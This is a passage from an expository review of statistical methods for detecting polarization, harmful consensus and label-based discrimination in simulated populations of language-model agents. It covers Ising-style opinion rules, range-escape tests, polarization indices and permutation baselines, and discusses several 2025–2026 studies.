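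Classical models also predict people's opinions only roughly. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a language-model simulation of real Twitter users discussing COVID-19 and the 2020 American election. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simulation's average error per user was 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election. The best classical model's errors were more than twice as large. Its error on the COVID-19 data, above 0.30, could hide a substantial departure from the baseline by any one user. However, the simulation's agents had the advantage of receiving details of each user's persona, emotions and behaviour, which contributed more to its accuracy than any other component.

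### A model from physics

All the models so far treat an opinion as a number that changes by a predictable amount. Because language models' answers vary, a rule that predicts probabilities may suit them better. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) takes such a rule from the Ising model of magnetism. Each atom in that model points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random.

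In the agent version, up and down are the two possible answers to a question. The questions were either mathematics problems with two options or political statements to accept or reject. In most runs, 32 agents exchanged messages for eight rounds. Links between them were friendly or unfriendly, and each agent received the messages from friendly and unfriendly neighbours in separate inboxes. The probability that an agent answers "yes" in the next round is

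P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ), with *h* = *F* × (sum of friendly neighbours' answers) + *U* × (sum of unfriendly neighbours' answers) + *g*

where "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1. *F* and *U* are the strengths of the two kinds of link, which El and colleagues build from three fitted numbers. The term *g* is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. If *h* is 0, both answers are equally likely, and if *h* is 2, the probability of "yes" is 88%.

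Across four language models and both kinds of question, *F* was between 0.99 and 3.03, while *U* was never above 0.73. *U* was positive in six of the eight cases, so in those cases agents moved towards their unfriendly neighbours too, though less strongly than towards friendly ones. Agents divide into hostile camps only if they push one another away, so the fitted rule usually predicts consensus.

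El and colleagues tested the rule on questions it had not been fitted to. Agents rarely change their answers from one round to the next, so predicting no change would look very accurate. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracy over four cases, in which an agent switches to "yes", switches to "no", stays at "yes" or stays at "no". Predicting no change then scores exactly 50%. The fitted rule scored 75% to 86%.

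Predicting a whole run from the starting opinions was harder, and the score fell to between 61% and 77%. In some settings, including the network hardly improved the predictions. For Llama 3.1 on mathematics questions, the rule scored 60.8% on random networks that had not been used to fit it. A rule that ignored the network and pulled every agent towards the overall average scored 60.5%, and copying the starting answers scored 56.8%.

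The rule, fitted to GPT-4o-mini on random networks, also worked well on other kinds of network. It scored between 85% and 98% on one-round predictions when the agents were arranged in grids or other new patterns. El and colleagues also tested groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One-round scores were about 80% and whole-run scores were about 70% or slightly less, so the approach is not limited to small, older models.

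Identical groups often ended differently when El and colleagues ran them again. The rule was better at predicting how often each type of outcome would occur, such as a reversal of the starting majority or a split that persists. Its predictions of the share of runs with a given outcome were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics questions and 5 for political ones. A flag based on this model should therefore compare many runs. If the model predicts a reversal in 10% of runs, one reversal means little, but 30 reversals in 100 independent runs would be hard to attribute to chance.

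#### Growing conviction

Physicists describe the state of a magnet with an *order parameter*, a single number averaged over all its atoms. El and colleagues used two such numbers for opinions, which they measured on a scale from −1 to 1 by asking each agent five times and averaging its answers. The *net opinion* is the average over all agents, and *conviction* is the average of the squared opinions:

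*n* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ

*c* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ²

Four agents with opinions of 1, 1, −1 and −1 have a net opinion of 0 and a conviction of 1, which indicates polarization. If their opinions are 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, the net opinion is still 0 but conviction is 0.04, so the agents are indifferent.

Conviction rose over time with every language model and both kinds of question. To see whether the fitted rule explained this, the researchers added a *temperature* that controls how random the agents' choices are. At a high temperature the net opinion stays near zero, and at a low one the group settles into a stable arrangement. The *critical temperature* lies between them, where the net opinion fluctuates most. The fitted groups were always below it, so weak opinions tended to strengthen. A sharp transition exists only in an infinitely large population, and the peak in fluctuations in a group of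 32 approximates it.

Agents in these populations therefore normally become more certain as they talk. A monitor that flagged any increase in average conviction would flag most runs, including those where the agents were converging on the right answer. On mathematics questions, groups moved from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and in the fitted rule, friendly neighbours with the correct answer had a stronger influence.

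Groups tended to drift to the right on political statements with three of the four language models. Any baseline that fits past runs well also reproduces their drift, so it would not flag a new group that moved right by the same amount. The researcher therefore has to judge separately whether the drift is harmless before accepting the runs as a baseline.

The rule also counts only which side each message's author is on, regardless of what the message says. If an agent began to threaten others, for instance, the threats would show up only through any unusual changes of opinion that followed.

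### Opinions outside the starting range

A mismatch between a fitted model and a run can just mean that the weights are wrong. Checking whether any opinion leaves the range of the starting opinions avoids this problem, because the test works for any weights. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it or higher than the largest. In DeGroot's model, every new opinion is an average of current ones, so if all the opinions start between 0.1 and 0.9, they stay in that range in every round. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds only the starting opinions to the average, so it has the same limits. Bounded confidence does too, since it only restricts whose opinions an agent averages.

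If K, L and M started with opinions of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and L later reached 0.97, these models could not produce that value with any choice of weights, network or stubbornness. A researcher can detect this from the logged opinions alone, without fitting a model.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) applied this test to groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent first gave probabilities for the five diseases it considered most likely. In each of five further rounds, it saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then revised its probabilities. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three language models. An opinion "escaped" if an agent's probability for the correct disease rose above the highest any agent had initially given it. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the probability of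 COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

How often this happened depended on how large an escape had to be:

| Language model | Runs with an escape above 0.02 | Runs with an escape above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | About 75% | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B | About 75% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 75% | 27% |

The figures for the smaller margin are approximate, which is why Llama's rate appears to rise with the stricter requirement.

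Random variation alone could produce many of the small escapes. Each run has three starting probabilities for the correct disease and 15 later ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be among the later ones in 83% of runs (15/18). The agents report rounded probabilities, so ties are likely and would lower this figure somewhat. A rate of 75% at the smaller margin is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond noise.

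The larger margin makes noise a less likely explanation, but the right margin depends on how much a language model's answers vary. Llama's probabilities swung much more within a run than the other two models' did, which may account for some of its escapes. As a control, each agent could reconsider its own answer five times without seeing anyone else's. Counting the escapes in that control would show how many to expect from noise or from being asked again, and a researcher could set the margin accordingly.

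Pokharel and Dantu explain the escapes with a *hidden anchor*, an opinion that each agent returns to whatever its neighbours say. In a simplified form of their rule for one neighbour, an agent's opinion *x* changes in each round by

α × (neighbour's opinion − *x*) + β × (anchor − *x*)

Suppose an agent and its neighbour both start at 0.60, the agent's anchor is 0.95, and β is 0.34, the average estimate for Llama. The neighbour has no effect because the two agree, but the anchor raises the agent's opinion by 0.34 × (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 0.12, to 0.72. The anchor resembles Probine and colleagues' bias term, except that each agent has its own.

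The anchor model fitted all three language models well on the runs used to estimate it, explaining 61% to 86% of the variation in opinion changes. When the researchers fitted it to two runs of a case and predicted the third, it explained 44% of the variation for Llama, compared with about 5% for the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models. For Qwen it did no better than those two, and for gpt-oss its predictions were far worse than using the average change. Good evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one language model and one task. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than from anything inside the language models, so they don't claim to have found an actual belief.

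An opinion that leaves the range rules out pure averaging, but anchors are only one possible explanation. An agent can also leave the range by moving away from a neighbour it dislikes, and El and colleagues found such repulsion in GPT-4o-mini on political statements. New information from outside the group could also push an agent out of the range.

The test loses power as populations become larger and more varied. Probine and colleagues gave their agents stances from −1 to 1, so if both extremes were present at the start, no agent could move outside the starting range. The test works better for smaller groups with similar starting opinions, such as a panel of agents reviewing one request.

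### Why an escape is not yet a harm

A good discussion should sometimes move opinions outside their starting range. Suppose two agents begin with no preference between two diagnoses, and each then finds independent evidence that makes the same diagnosis 60% likely. Each piece of evidence gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and together they give 2.25 to 1, so both agents should be 69% confident after sharing their evidence. Averaging their opinions would leave them at 60%, which wastes half of the evidence.

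The escapes that Pokharel and Dantu counted were all increases in confidence in the correct disease, so each one was an improvement. But Llama, which had the most escapes above 0.10, gave the correct disease the highest average probability in only 43% of its final rounds, compared with 57% for each of the other two models. Frequent escapes therefore weren't associated with better diagnoses or with any obvious sign of harm. With only ten cases, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

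Harm can also occur within the range of starting opinions. If one agent starts out favouring a bad treatment, like the biased clinician in Huang and colleagues' medical experiment, and the others come to favour it too, the group's opinions are still within that range. DeGroot's model can reproduce this outcome if the clinician has a large influence weight.

A researcher can find the round in which an agent's opinion first left the range and read the messages the agent received just before. A counterfactual test of those messages would then show whether the other agents contributed to the escape.

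## Measuring polarization, harmful consensus and discrimination

When a biased clinician persuades the rest of a medical team to adopt a bad treatment, the team becomes more united. Most statistics about a population's opinions measure division, so this change would look like an improvement. These statistics also measure different kinds of division, so a population can look badly split on one measure and fairly united on another.

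### How divided is a population?

*Opinion variance* is the average squared distance between the agents' opinions and the mean opinion:

variance = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − mean)²

It rises with any spread of opinion, whether or not the agents form camps. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that gives extra weight to large camps:

*ER* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ¹⁺ᵅ *p*ⱼ |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|

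Here *y*ᵢ is the opinion of camp *i* and *p*ᵢ is its share of the population. The number α, at most about 1.6, sets how much the size of a camp matters. If α were 0, the index would be the average difference in opinion between two agents, which the Gini coefficient is also built from. The examples below use α = 1.

Other measures use the links between agents. The *E–I index* compares the number of links between groups, *E* for external, with the number inside them, *I* for internal:

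E–I = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

It runs from −1, when every link stays inside a group, to 1, when every link crosses. The groups can be fixed labels, such as political parties, or agents with similar opinions. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model*, list two more measures:

polarization = Σ (*z*ᵢ − mean)², summed over agents

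disagreement = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)², summed over links

where *z*ᵢ is agent *i*'s final opinion. Network polarization is just the variance multiplied by the number of agents, so only disagreement depends on who is linked to whom.

Consider four populations of eight agents with eight links each and opinions from −1 to 1:

- **Spread:** two agents each at −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, in a ring where neighbours hold the same or the next opinion.
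- **Camps apart:** four agents at −0.6 and four at 0.6, with seven links inside the camps and one between them.
- **Camps mixed:** the same opinions, with two links inside the camps and six between them.
- **Agreement:** all eight agents at 0.9.

For the E–I index, agents on the same side of zero count as one group.

| Population | Variance | Esteban–Ray | Network polarization | Disagreement | E–I |
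|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.45 | 0.19 | 3.60 | 2.16 | −0.50 |
| Camps apart | 0.36 | 0.30 | 2.88 | 1.44 | −0.75 |
| Camps mixed | 0.36 | 0.30 | 2.88 | 8.64 | 0.50 |
| Agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The spread population is the most divided as measured by variance, but the two populations with camps score higher on the Esteban–Ray index. Disagreement is by far the highest in the mixed camps, although agents there are also the most likely to hear the other side.

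In the last population, four of the measures are zero, and they would stay zero whether everyone supported a fair rule, everyone supported a cruel one, or a single influential agent had pulled the whole group to its own opinion. The E–I index is −1 because there are no agents on the other side to link to. Two hostile camps with no contact would also score −1, so the index cannot distinguish complete unity from complete segregation when opinions define the groups.

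Wang and colleagues also list *controversy*, the sum of the squared opinions, which equals El and colleagues' conviction measure multiplied by the number of agents. It is 6.48 in the last population, but it would be just as high if the agents agreed equally strongly on something good. It depends, too, on which opinion is scored as 0. Wang and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, so the controversy among eight agents is 8 if they are all completely in favour and 0 if they are all completely opposed.

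The Esteban–Ray index depends on which agents the researcher groups into a camp. If the agents within each of the two camps had very slightly different opinions and the researcher treated each agent as a separate camp, the index would fall from 0.30 to about 0.08. The E–I index depends on group sizes. If 100 agents divide 90 to 10 and form links at random, most links will fall inside the larger group, and the index will be about −0.64.

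### A more equal feed with more influential extremes

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network in which these measures conflicted. It had 500 language-model agents with personas based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about the news, repost something or follow another agent. Each agent's timeline contained five posts from agents it followed and five popular posts from agents it didn't.

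Over five runs with GPT-4o-mini, the E–I index by political affiliation averaged −0.84, so about 92% of links joined agents with the same affiliation. The Gini coefficient of follower counts was 0.83. More partisan agents had slightly more influence, with extremity correlating at 0.11 with follower count and 0.09 with reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes to the platform. One replaced the popular posts from strangers with the most recent ones. The Gini of followers fell to 0.51, and the Gini of reposts fell from 0.94 to 0.73. The most-followed agent had 56 followers on average instead of 203, while the average agent still had 6.9. Assigning the same number of followers at random would give a Gini of about 0.21, so attention was still unequal, though much less than before.

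However, the correlation between extremity and influence rose under the chronological feed. Larooij and Törnberg chart the increase but do not state its size in the text. A researcher using a Gini threshold of 0.7 would have flagged the original feed and cleared the chronological one, while a researcher using a threshold on this correlation could have done the opposite. The chronological feed did not reduce partisan sorting either.

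Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in a feed without popular ones. But the correlation could also rise for a purely statistical reason, because

correlation = slope × (spread of extremity) / (spread of followers)

where the slope is the number of extra followers that go with each extra point of extremity. Breaking up the largest followings reduces the spread of followers. If that spread halved and extreme agents kept exactly the same advantage in followers, the correlation would double. Comparing the average number of followers of extreme and moderate agents under each feed would show whether the advantage itself grew.

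The original correlation was also weak, at 0.11, which means extremity accounts for about 1% of the variation in followers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was only 0.01.

Another change, which favoured posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning, had the opposite trade-off. It weakened the link between extremity and influence and raised the E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74, but it also concentrated attention slightly more on a few high-scoring posts.

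Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media rather than in its algorithms. The partisan sorting supports this conclusion, since it persisted through every change. The concentration of followers is weaker evidence, because half of every timeline on the original platform consisted of popular posts, and removing these cut the Gini coefficient by more than a third. Larooij and Törnberg nonetheless describe that platform as having no recommendation algorithm.

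Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* describes an analysis of roughly 20 million real posts. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 American election and nearly 80% after it. This favours chronological feeds, but it does not settle which flag to trust, because it concerns what users see, not who gains followers.

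### Fewer differences, less contact

Measures disagree on more than one simulated platform. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations to test how the mix of personalities in a population affects polarization. Most runs had 100 agents on a simulated social network for 30 rounds. Each agent's instructions set its level of each of five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness. Every five rounds, the agents privately rated their opinions on topics such as gun control on a scale from −3 to 3.

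The table compares ordinary populations with highly agreeable ones, using the study's main language model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Ordinary | Highly agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion variance | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| Average distance from neutral | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| Replies to someone on the opposing side | 72 of 435 | 25 of 598 |

The agreeable populations were less polarized as measured by variance, but their opinions were more extreme, and agents rarely replied to anyone who disagreed with them. A shortage of opponents doesn't fully explain this, because the number of pairs with opposing opinions was only 17% lower than in ordinary populations. If replies between opponents had fallen by the same proportion, they would have made up about 80 of the 598 replies.

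Populations with very similar personalities showed the same pattern. Their opinions varied less than those of diverse populations, but they were more segregated. Bin Tareaf calls these populations consensual echo chambers. High neuroticism instead produced two lasting camps of almost equal size in one typical run.

More openness increased polarization in disagreeable populations but reduced it in agreeable ones, so a study that varied only openness could have found either effect.

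The simulated feed favoured posts by agents with similar opinions, which might have created the segregation. Bin Tareaf reran ten of the conditions without this preference, and 33 of 36 effects kept their direction. The choice of topics mattered more. When the study used six topics instead of two, five sizeable effects changed direction. Opinions on immigration also responded much less to personality than opinions on the other topics, so a study of immigration alone would have found little.

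The agents also estimated real quantities, such as national statistics, and Bin Tareaf assessed each group's performance by comparing its average estimates with the true values. None of the polarization measures predicted worse estimates. Populations with more replies across the divide tended to make more accurate estimates, and this was the only one of four associations that held after Bin Tareaf applied statistical controls. The association comes from differences between kinds of population, so it doesn't show that getting agents to argue with their opponents would make a given group more accurate. It is still a reason to count such replies as well as measure the variance, which was lowest in some of the populations that talked across the divide least.

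### When consensus is the harm

A slight preference shared by agents can grow into near-unanimous agreement. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026, ICML) studied how this happens. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents debated which shares to buy. In another, six agents judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. All six agents used the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

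Okawa varied the *temperature*, or randomness, of the language models' output from 0 to 1.5. Below about 0.5, leanings in the first round led to a biased consensus within one or two more rounds. The investors concentrated on American shares, and the judges preferred answers from their own model. Performance was also worse than at higher temperatures. (For the investors, the baseline should not be zero, because American companies make up more than half of the world's stock market by value.)

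#### The predicted threshold

To explain the pattern, Okawa adapted the same kind of magnet model that El and colleagues used. The two options again count as +1 and −1, and *m* is the average choice. Leaving out random fluctuations, the average in the next round is

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(λρ*N* × *m*(*t*) + *h*) / *T*]

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here *N* is the number of agents, ρ is the share of the others that each agent can see, and λ is conformity, the pull of each visible choice. The term *h* is each agent's own leaning, and *T* is the noise, which Okawa equates with temperature.

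Suppose that λρ*N* is 1, *h* is 0.05 and *T* is 0.5. An agent acting alone picks the favoured option about 55% of the time. Once the agents can see one another's choices, the expected share of agents picking it rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% in the next four rounds. If *T* is 1.5 instead, the share never rises above about 55%.

The outcome depends on whether λρ*N* / *T* is above or below 1. Above 1, each shift in the average choice causes a larger shift in the next round, until almost everyone agrees. Below 1, the shifts die out. As with El and colleagues' rule, the transition between these outcomes is gradual in a small group, and chance in the early rounds can lead the group to settle on the option it did not initially favour.

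Variance would not detect any of this. For choices of +1 and −1, it equals 1 − *m*², so in the example it falls from 0.99 to below 0.10 as the bias takes over. The absolute value of *m* rises from 0.10 to above 0.95 and would be a much better warning. But like conviction, it also rises when agents converge on the right answer.

Okawa avoided this ambiguity by using questions with no right answer, so any strong group preference indicated bias. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should do a set of tasks, such as coordinating security or arranging food. Researchers could ask saved copies of the agents in other simulations similar questions, such as which to fund of two requests that differ only in the names.

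#### Is it conformity or just low temperature?

Across language models from five families, groups at low temperature reached near-unanimity even when individual bias was weak, as the theory predicts. But lower temperature also makes each agent more consistent. An agent that picks one option 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it about 98% of the time at 0.1, so ten such agents would nearly all agree without communicating.

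Okawa also estimated conformity from the debates, and the estimates were negative for the GPT models. Agents with negative conformity move away from the majority, so under the theory, mutual influence cannot explain their agreement. The estimates were positive for DeepSeek and for most of the Llama and Qwen models without further tuning. To test whether agreement comes from interaction or was already present in the agents' independent answers, a researcher can compare the last round with the first at the same temperature, because agents answer the first round independently. Okawa's investors and judges became more biased after the first round, which is better evidence that interaction had an effect than unanimity in the last round.

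The theory also suggests remedies. Letting each agent see fewer of the others reduced consensus, and so did mixing language models. When Okawa varied a planted bias, the average choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three identical agents, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Mixing agents with slightly different temperatures reduced bias and improved performance in the investment and judging tasks. The effect of showing agents one another's confidence is unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as increasing conformity and in another as reducing it.

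### Trust that follows a label

Discrimination between groups of agents need not involve opinions. Agents may distrust everyone with a different label, even those they agree with. If the distrust is mutual, both groups might still get the same share of their requests approved, so a parity gap could be zero. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) model opinions, trust and labels together.

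The agents in these populations are mathematical learners, not language models. Each has a list of 30 numbers, its *weights*, that determine whether it answers yes or no on any issue. It also has an estimate of how much it can trust each of the other agents, and a label, A or B, unrelated to the issues.

At each step, one agent tells another its answer to a randomly chosen issue. Let *a* be the probability that the listener gives to that answer being right, and *u* the probability that it gives to the speaker being unreliable. An unreliable speaker reports the opposite of the truth, so the listener expected to hear this message with probability

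*Z* = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

If *a* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.1, *Z* is 0.82. The listener learns little because a trusted agent has told it what it already believed. If *u* is instead 0.9, *Z* is only 0.18. The listener is then wrong about either the issue or the speaker, and it mostly revises whichever belief it is less sure of.

Under this rule, a listener trusts another agent more when they agree and less when they disagree. It moves towards the answers of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts. The rule is close to ideal for one student learning from one teacher who may be unreliable.

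To add prejudice, Caticha and colleagues make a share *f* of the agents overestimate how much they agree with speakers who share their label, and underestimate how much they agree with the others. The strength of this shift is *b*. With a *b* of 0.5, a listener with no opinion on an issue acts as if an answer from its own group were 69% likely to be right, and the same answer from the other group 31% likely. A negative *b* favours the other group.

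#### Three order parameters, four states

For every pair of agents, let ρ be the similarity of their weights, τ their average trust in each other, and *g* their label match. Similarity and trust run from −1 to 1, and *g* is 1 if the labels are the same and −1 if they differ. The three order parameters are averages over all pairs:

opinion–trust = average of ρ × τ

trust–label = average of τ × *g*

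opinion–label = average of *g* × ρ

The researchers simulated populations of 100 agents with five issues, for 300 values of *b* combined with 300 values of *f*. Each agent heard from each other agent about 500 times. Four kinds of outcome appeared:

| State | Opinion–trust | Trust–label | Opinion–label | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization without discrimination | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 | Bias is weak or rare |
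| Discrimination with opinion alignment | Positive | Positive | Positive | Agents favour their own group, and most are biased |
| Discrimination without opinion alignment | Positive | Positive | Near 0 | Bias is strong, but many agents are unbiased |
| Frustrated out-group favouritism | Near 0 | Negative | Near 0 | Bias towards the other group is common |

In polarization without discrimination, the population splits into two camps that agree internally and distrust each other, even if no agent is biased. Small differences at the start, rather than labels, determine which camp each agent joins. In discrimination with opinion alignment, the camps match the labels.

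Discrimination is harder to notice when opinions do not align with group labels. Agents trust their own group more, although the two groups do not hold systematically different opinions. The unbiased agents maintain a division of opinion that is unrelated to labels. This state persists rather than developing into full alignment. In smaller populations of 40, with a *b* of 1 and half the agents biased, extending the runs from 500 to a million interactions per pair raised the opinion–label parameter only from 0.033 to 0.034, compared with 0.597 in a population with full alignment. An E–I index or a comparison of the groups' opinions would therefore show little sign of the discrimination, unless agents also chose their links by trust.

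In the last state, agents distrust their own group and trust the other. Physicists call relations "frustrated" when they cannot all be satisfied together. Three agents with the same label who all distrust one another cannot be sorted into two friendly camps, because at least two of them would end up in the same camp. Opinions therefore never settle into a pattern.

#### What a single-agent test leaves out

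Caticha and colleagues argue that testing agents one at a time cannot identify the state of a population. A test might show that an agent has a *b* of 0.5, but the population polarizes without regard to labels if that agent is the only biased one, and discriminates if all the others share its bias. When the researchers expanded the agenda from five issues to 100, the same four states appeared, but opinions lined up with labels over a much larger range of conditions.

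The argument is convincing for a test of one agent but less so for tests of every agent, because someone who measured each agent's bias, knew the agenda and had an accurate model of how the agents learn could simulate the population and predict its state. This is roughly how Caticha and colleagues drew their map. In practice, the accurate model is the hard part to obtain, and measuring trust, opinions and labels directly in the population avoids the need for one.

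The results also depend on the learning rule. Caticha and colleagues report that a simpler rule, which strengthens associations without optimising them, does not lead to discrimination. To find out whether language models learn in the way the theory requires, the researchers tested one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at low reasoning effort.

To measure changes of opinion, the researchers gave the model fictional historical records about, for instance, which of two canal locks opened earlier. An analyst with a known record of accuracy then gave an answer, and the researchers measured how much contrary evidence the model needed to change its opinion. The opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In a separate experiment, the model rated another agent's judgment before and after receiving a new statement from that agent. Trust moved in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712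 measurements.

These tests covered how one language model responds to one message. They did not include labels, prejudice or a population of language models. It is still unknown whether the four states occur among language-model agents, and Caticha and colleagues name this question as the next step.

### What counts as zero in a small population

The order parameters also need care in populations much smaller than 100. Suppose four agents completely trust those they agree with and completely distrust the others. Agents 1 and 2 say yes, and agents 3 and 4 say no. Agents 1 and 3 have label A, and agents 2 and 4 have label B, so each label is split evenly between the two opinions.

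| Pair | Trust τ | Label match *g* | τ × *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The trust–label parameter is −2/6, or −1/3. Trust is unrelated to labels here, so the negative value does not mean that the agents favour the other group. It is negative because no agent is paired with itself, and such a pair would always have matching labels and full trust. With *N* agents and the same exact balance, the value is −1/(*N* − 1). That is −0.14 for eight agents and −0.01 for the 100 in the main simulations, where it makes no practical difference.

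Labels can be unrelated to trust without being exactly balanced across the camps. If a researcher gives two of the four agents label A at random, there are six possible assignments. In four of them, the parameter is −1/3. In the other two, the labels happen to match the camps and the parameter is 1, the same as for perfect discrimination. The average over all six is 1/9. With eight agents in two equal camps, random labels give −0.14 about half the time, 0.14 in most other cases and 1 in about 3% of cases, so a single run can show complete discrimination by chance.

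The error is larger when the groups differ in size. If 90 of 100 agents have label A and everyone trusts everyone completely, the trust–label parameter is 0.64, because most pairs share a label. For the same reason, the E–I index of random links is −0.64.

Researchers can handle all these cases by keeping the measured trust between agents fixed, shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the parameter after each shuffle. In the population where everyone trusts everyone, every shuffle gives 0.64, so the measured 0.64 is not evidence of discrimination. With four agents, even the highest possible value appears in a third of the shuffles, so a single run of that size cannot show that trust follows the labels.

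## When a reading counts as a warning

Shuffling the labels is one way to get a baseline for a statistic, but there are others. The choice of baseline determines which explanations a flag can rule out.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same agents alone | Models, instructions and questions | Something happened between the agents |
| The same record with shuffled labels | Outcomes and group sizes | Outcomes depend on the labels |
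| A paired run with one change | Everything except the change and chance | The change had an effect |

### The same agents alone

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) compared single language models with groups of six. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated their agreement with 90 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about harming someone for a greater good, and others were about helping strangers at one's own expense. Each model rated every statement 12 times alone. For each statement, 12 new groups of each model also discussed it for four rounds in a shared chat. The researchers then repeated everything with reversed versions of the statements.

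Single models received the same instructions as the groups, including the false claim that they belonged to a group, so differences in wording could not explain differences in the ratings. The first agent to speak in a group has not yet read anything from the others, so its answers should be similar to the single-model baseline. In all 12 comparisons (six models, with original and reversed statements), the two did not differ significantly.

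After four rounds, group and solo answers differed clearly in six of the 12 comparisons, and a seventh was borderline. Erisken and colleagues describe this as two thirds. Most of the differences were small. If groups and single models answered alike, a random solo answer and a random group answer would each be higher half the time, ignoring ties. In five of the six clear cases, the published test statistics imply a split between 53–47 and 58–42. With thousands of answers, a test can detect shifts too small to matter, so a threshold should specify how large a shift would be worrying as well as how unlikely it is to be chance.

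The sixth case, Llama 3.1 8B on the reversed statements, split about 71–29, but missing answers may explain part of this. The analysis kept only 2,729 of the 6,480 answers that the Llama groups should have produced, compared with 943 of 1,080 solo answers. Llama agents often replied that the group had already agreed, and the software discarded such replies as off topic. The remaining answers may therefore come disproportionately from groups still arguing.

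### Six answers or one?

Erisken and colleagues counted each agent's final answer as a separate observation, which gave up to 6,480 observations from 1,080 groups. But most groups converged on a single answer, and once one member's answer is known, the other five add little information. The effective number of observations is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of agents in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same group. With six agents and a correlation of 0.8, 6,480 answers are worth about 1,300 independent ones. A margin of error that ignores this is less than half as wide as it should be.

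The mistake probably matters little here. In a rough recalculation that counts each group once, the borderline difference is no longer significant, but the other six still are.

Correlation between an agent's requests matters more in small populations. In the eight-agent example, chance would usually produce a parity gap of at most 0.22 if all 80 requests were independent. If each agent's ten requests have a correlation of only 0.2 with one another, that limit rises to about 0.37. Chance could then produce a gap of 0.30, so treating that gap as a warning could raise a false alarm.

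Sometimes a single early message influences every agent in a run, so all their outcomes depend on the same chance event. It is then safest to count the whole run as one observation. If a thousand agents in one run all adopt the same rule, the researcher has observed one outcome and needs more runs to find out whether it was likely.

### Shuffling the record

A *permutation test* uses the observed data to build a baseline. Suppose a researcher suspects that letting agents exchange messages concentrates their earnings, and runs the simulation four times with messages and four times without. The Gini coefficients are 0.44, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.36 with messages, and 0.35, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27 without.

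If messages made no difference, any four of the eight runs could have been the ones with messages. There are 70 ways to choose those four, and only the actual choice gives a difference in averages as large as the observed 0.085. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance alone, is therefore 1/70, or 0.014.

The test doesn't require the Gini coefficient to follow any particular distribution, but it needs enough runs. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups, so the p-value can't be below 0.05, however large the effect. For a two-sided test, which could also detect a fall in the Gini, the minimum is 0.10. Huang and colleagues' bargaining experiment had three runs per condition.

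The researcher must also decide what to shuffle. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied groups of ten agents that each guessed a number, trying to make their guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl wanted to know whether a group's behaviour contained information about its future that no single agent's did.

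The first baseline shuffled guesses among the agents, which removes any stable roles. The second shifted the agents' sequences of guesses in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks any coordination between agents. A result that stands out from the first baseline but not the second would suggest stable differences between agents rather than coordination.

A shuffle that removes too much of the record's structure can cause false alarms. An agent's successive guesses depend on one another, so shuffling them individually would make the real record look unusual even if the agents did not influence each other. To reduce this problem, Riedl also shuffled blocks of two rounds instead of single rounds.

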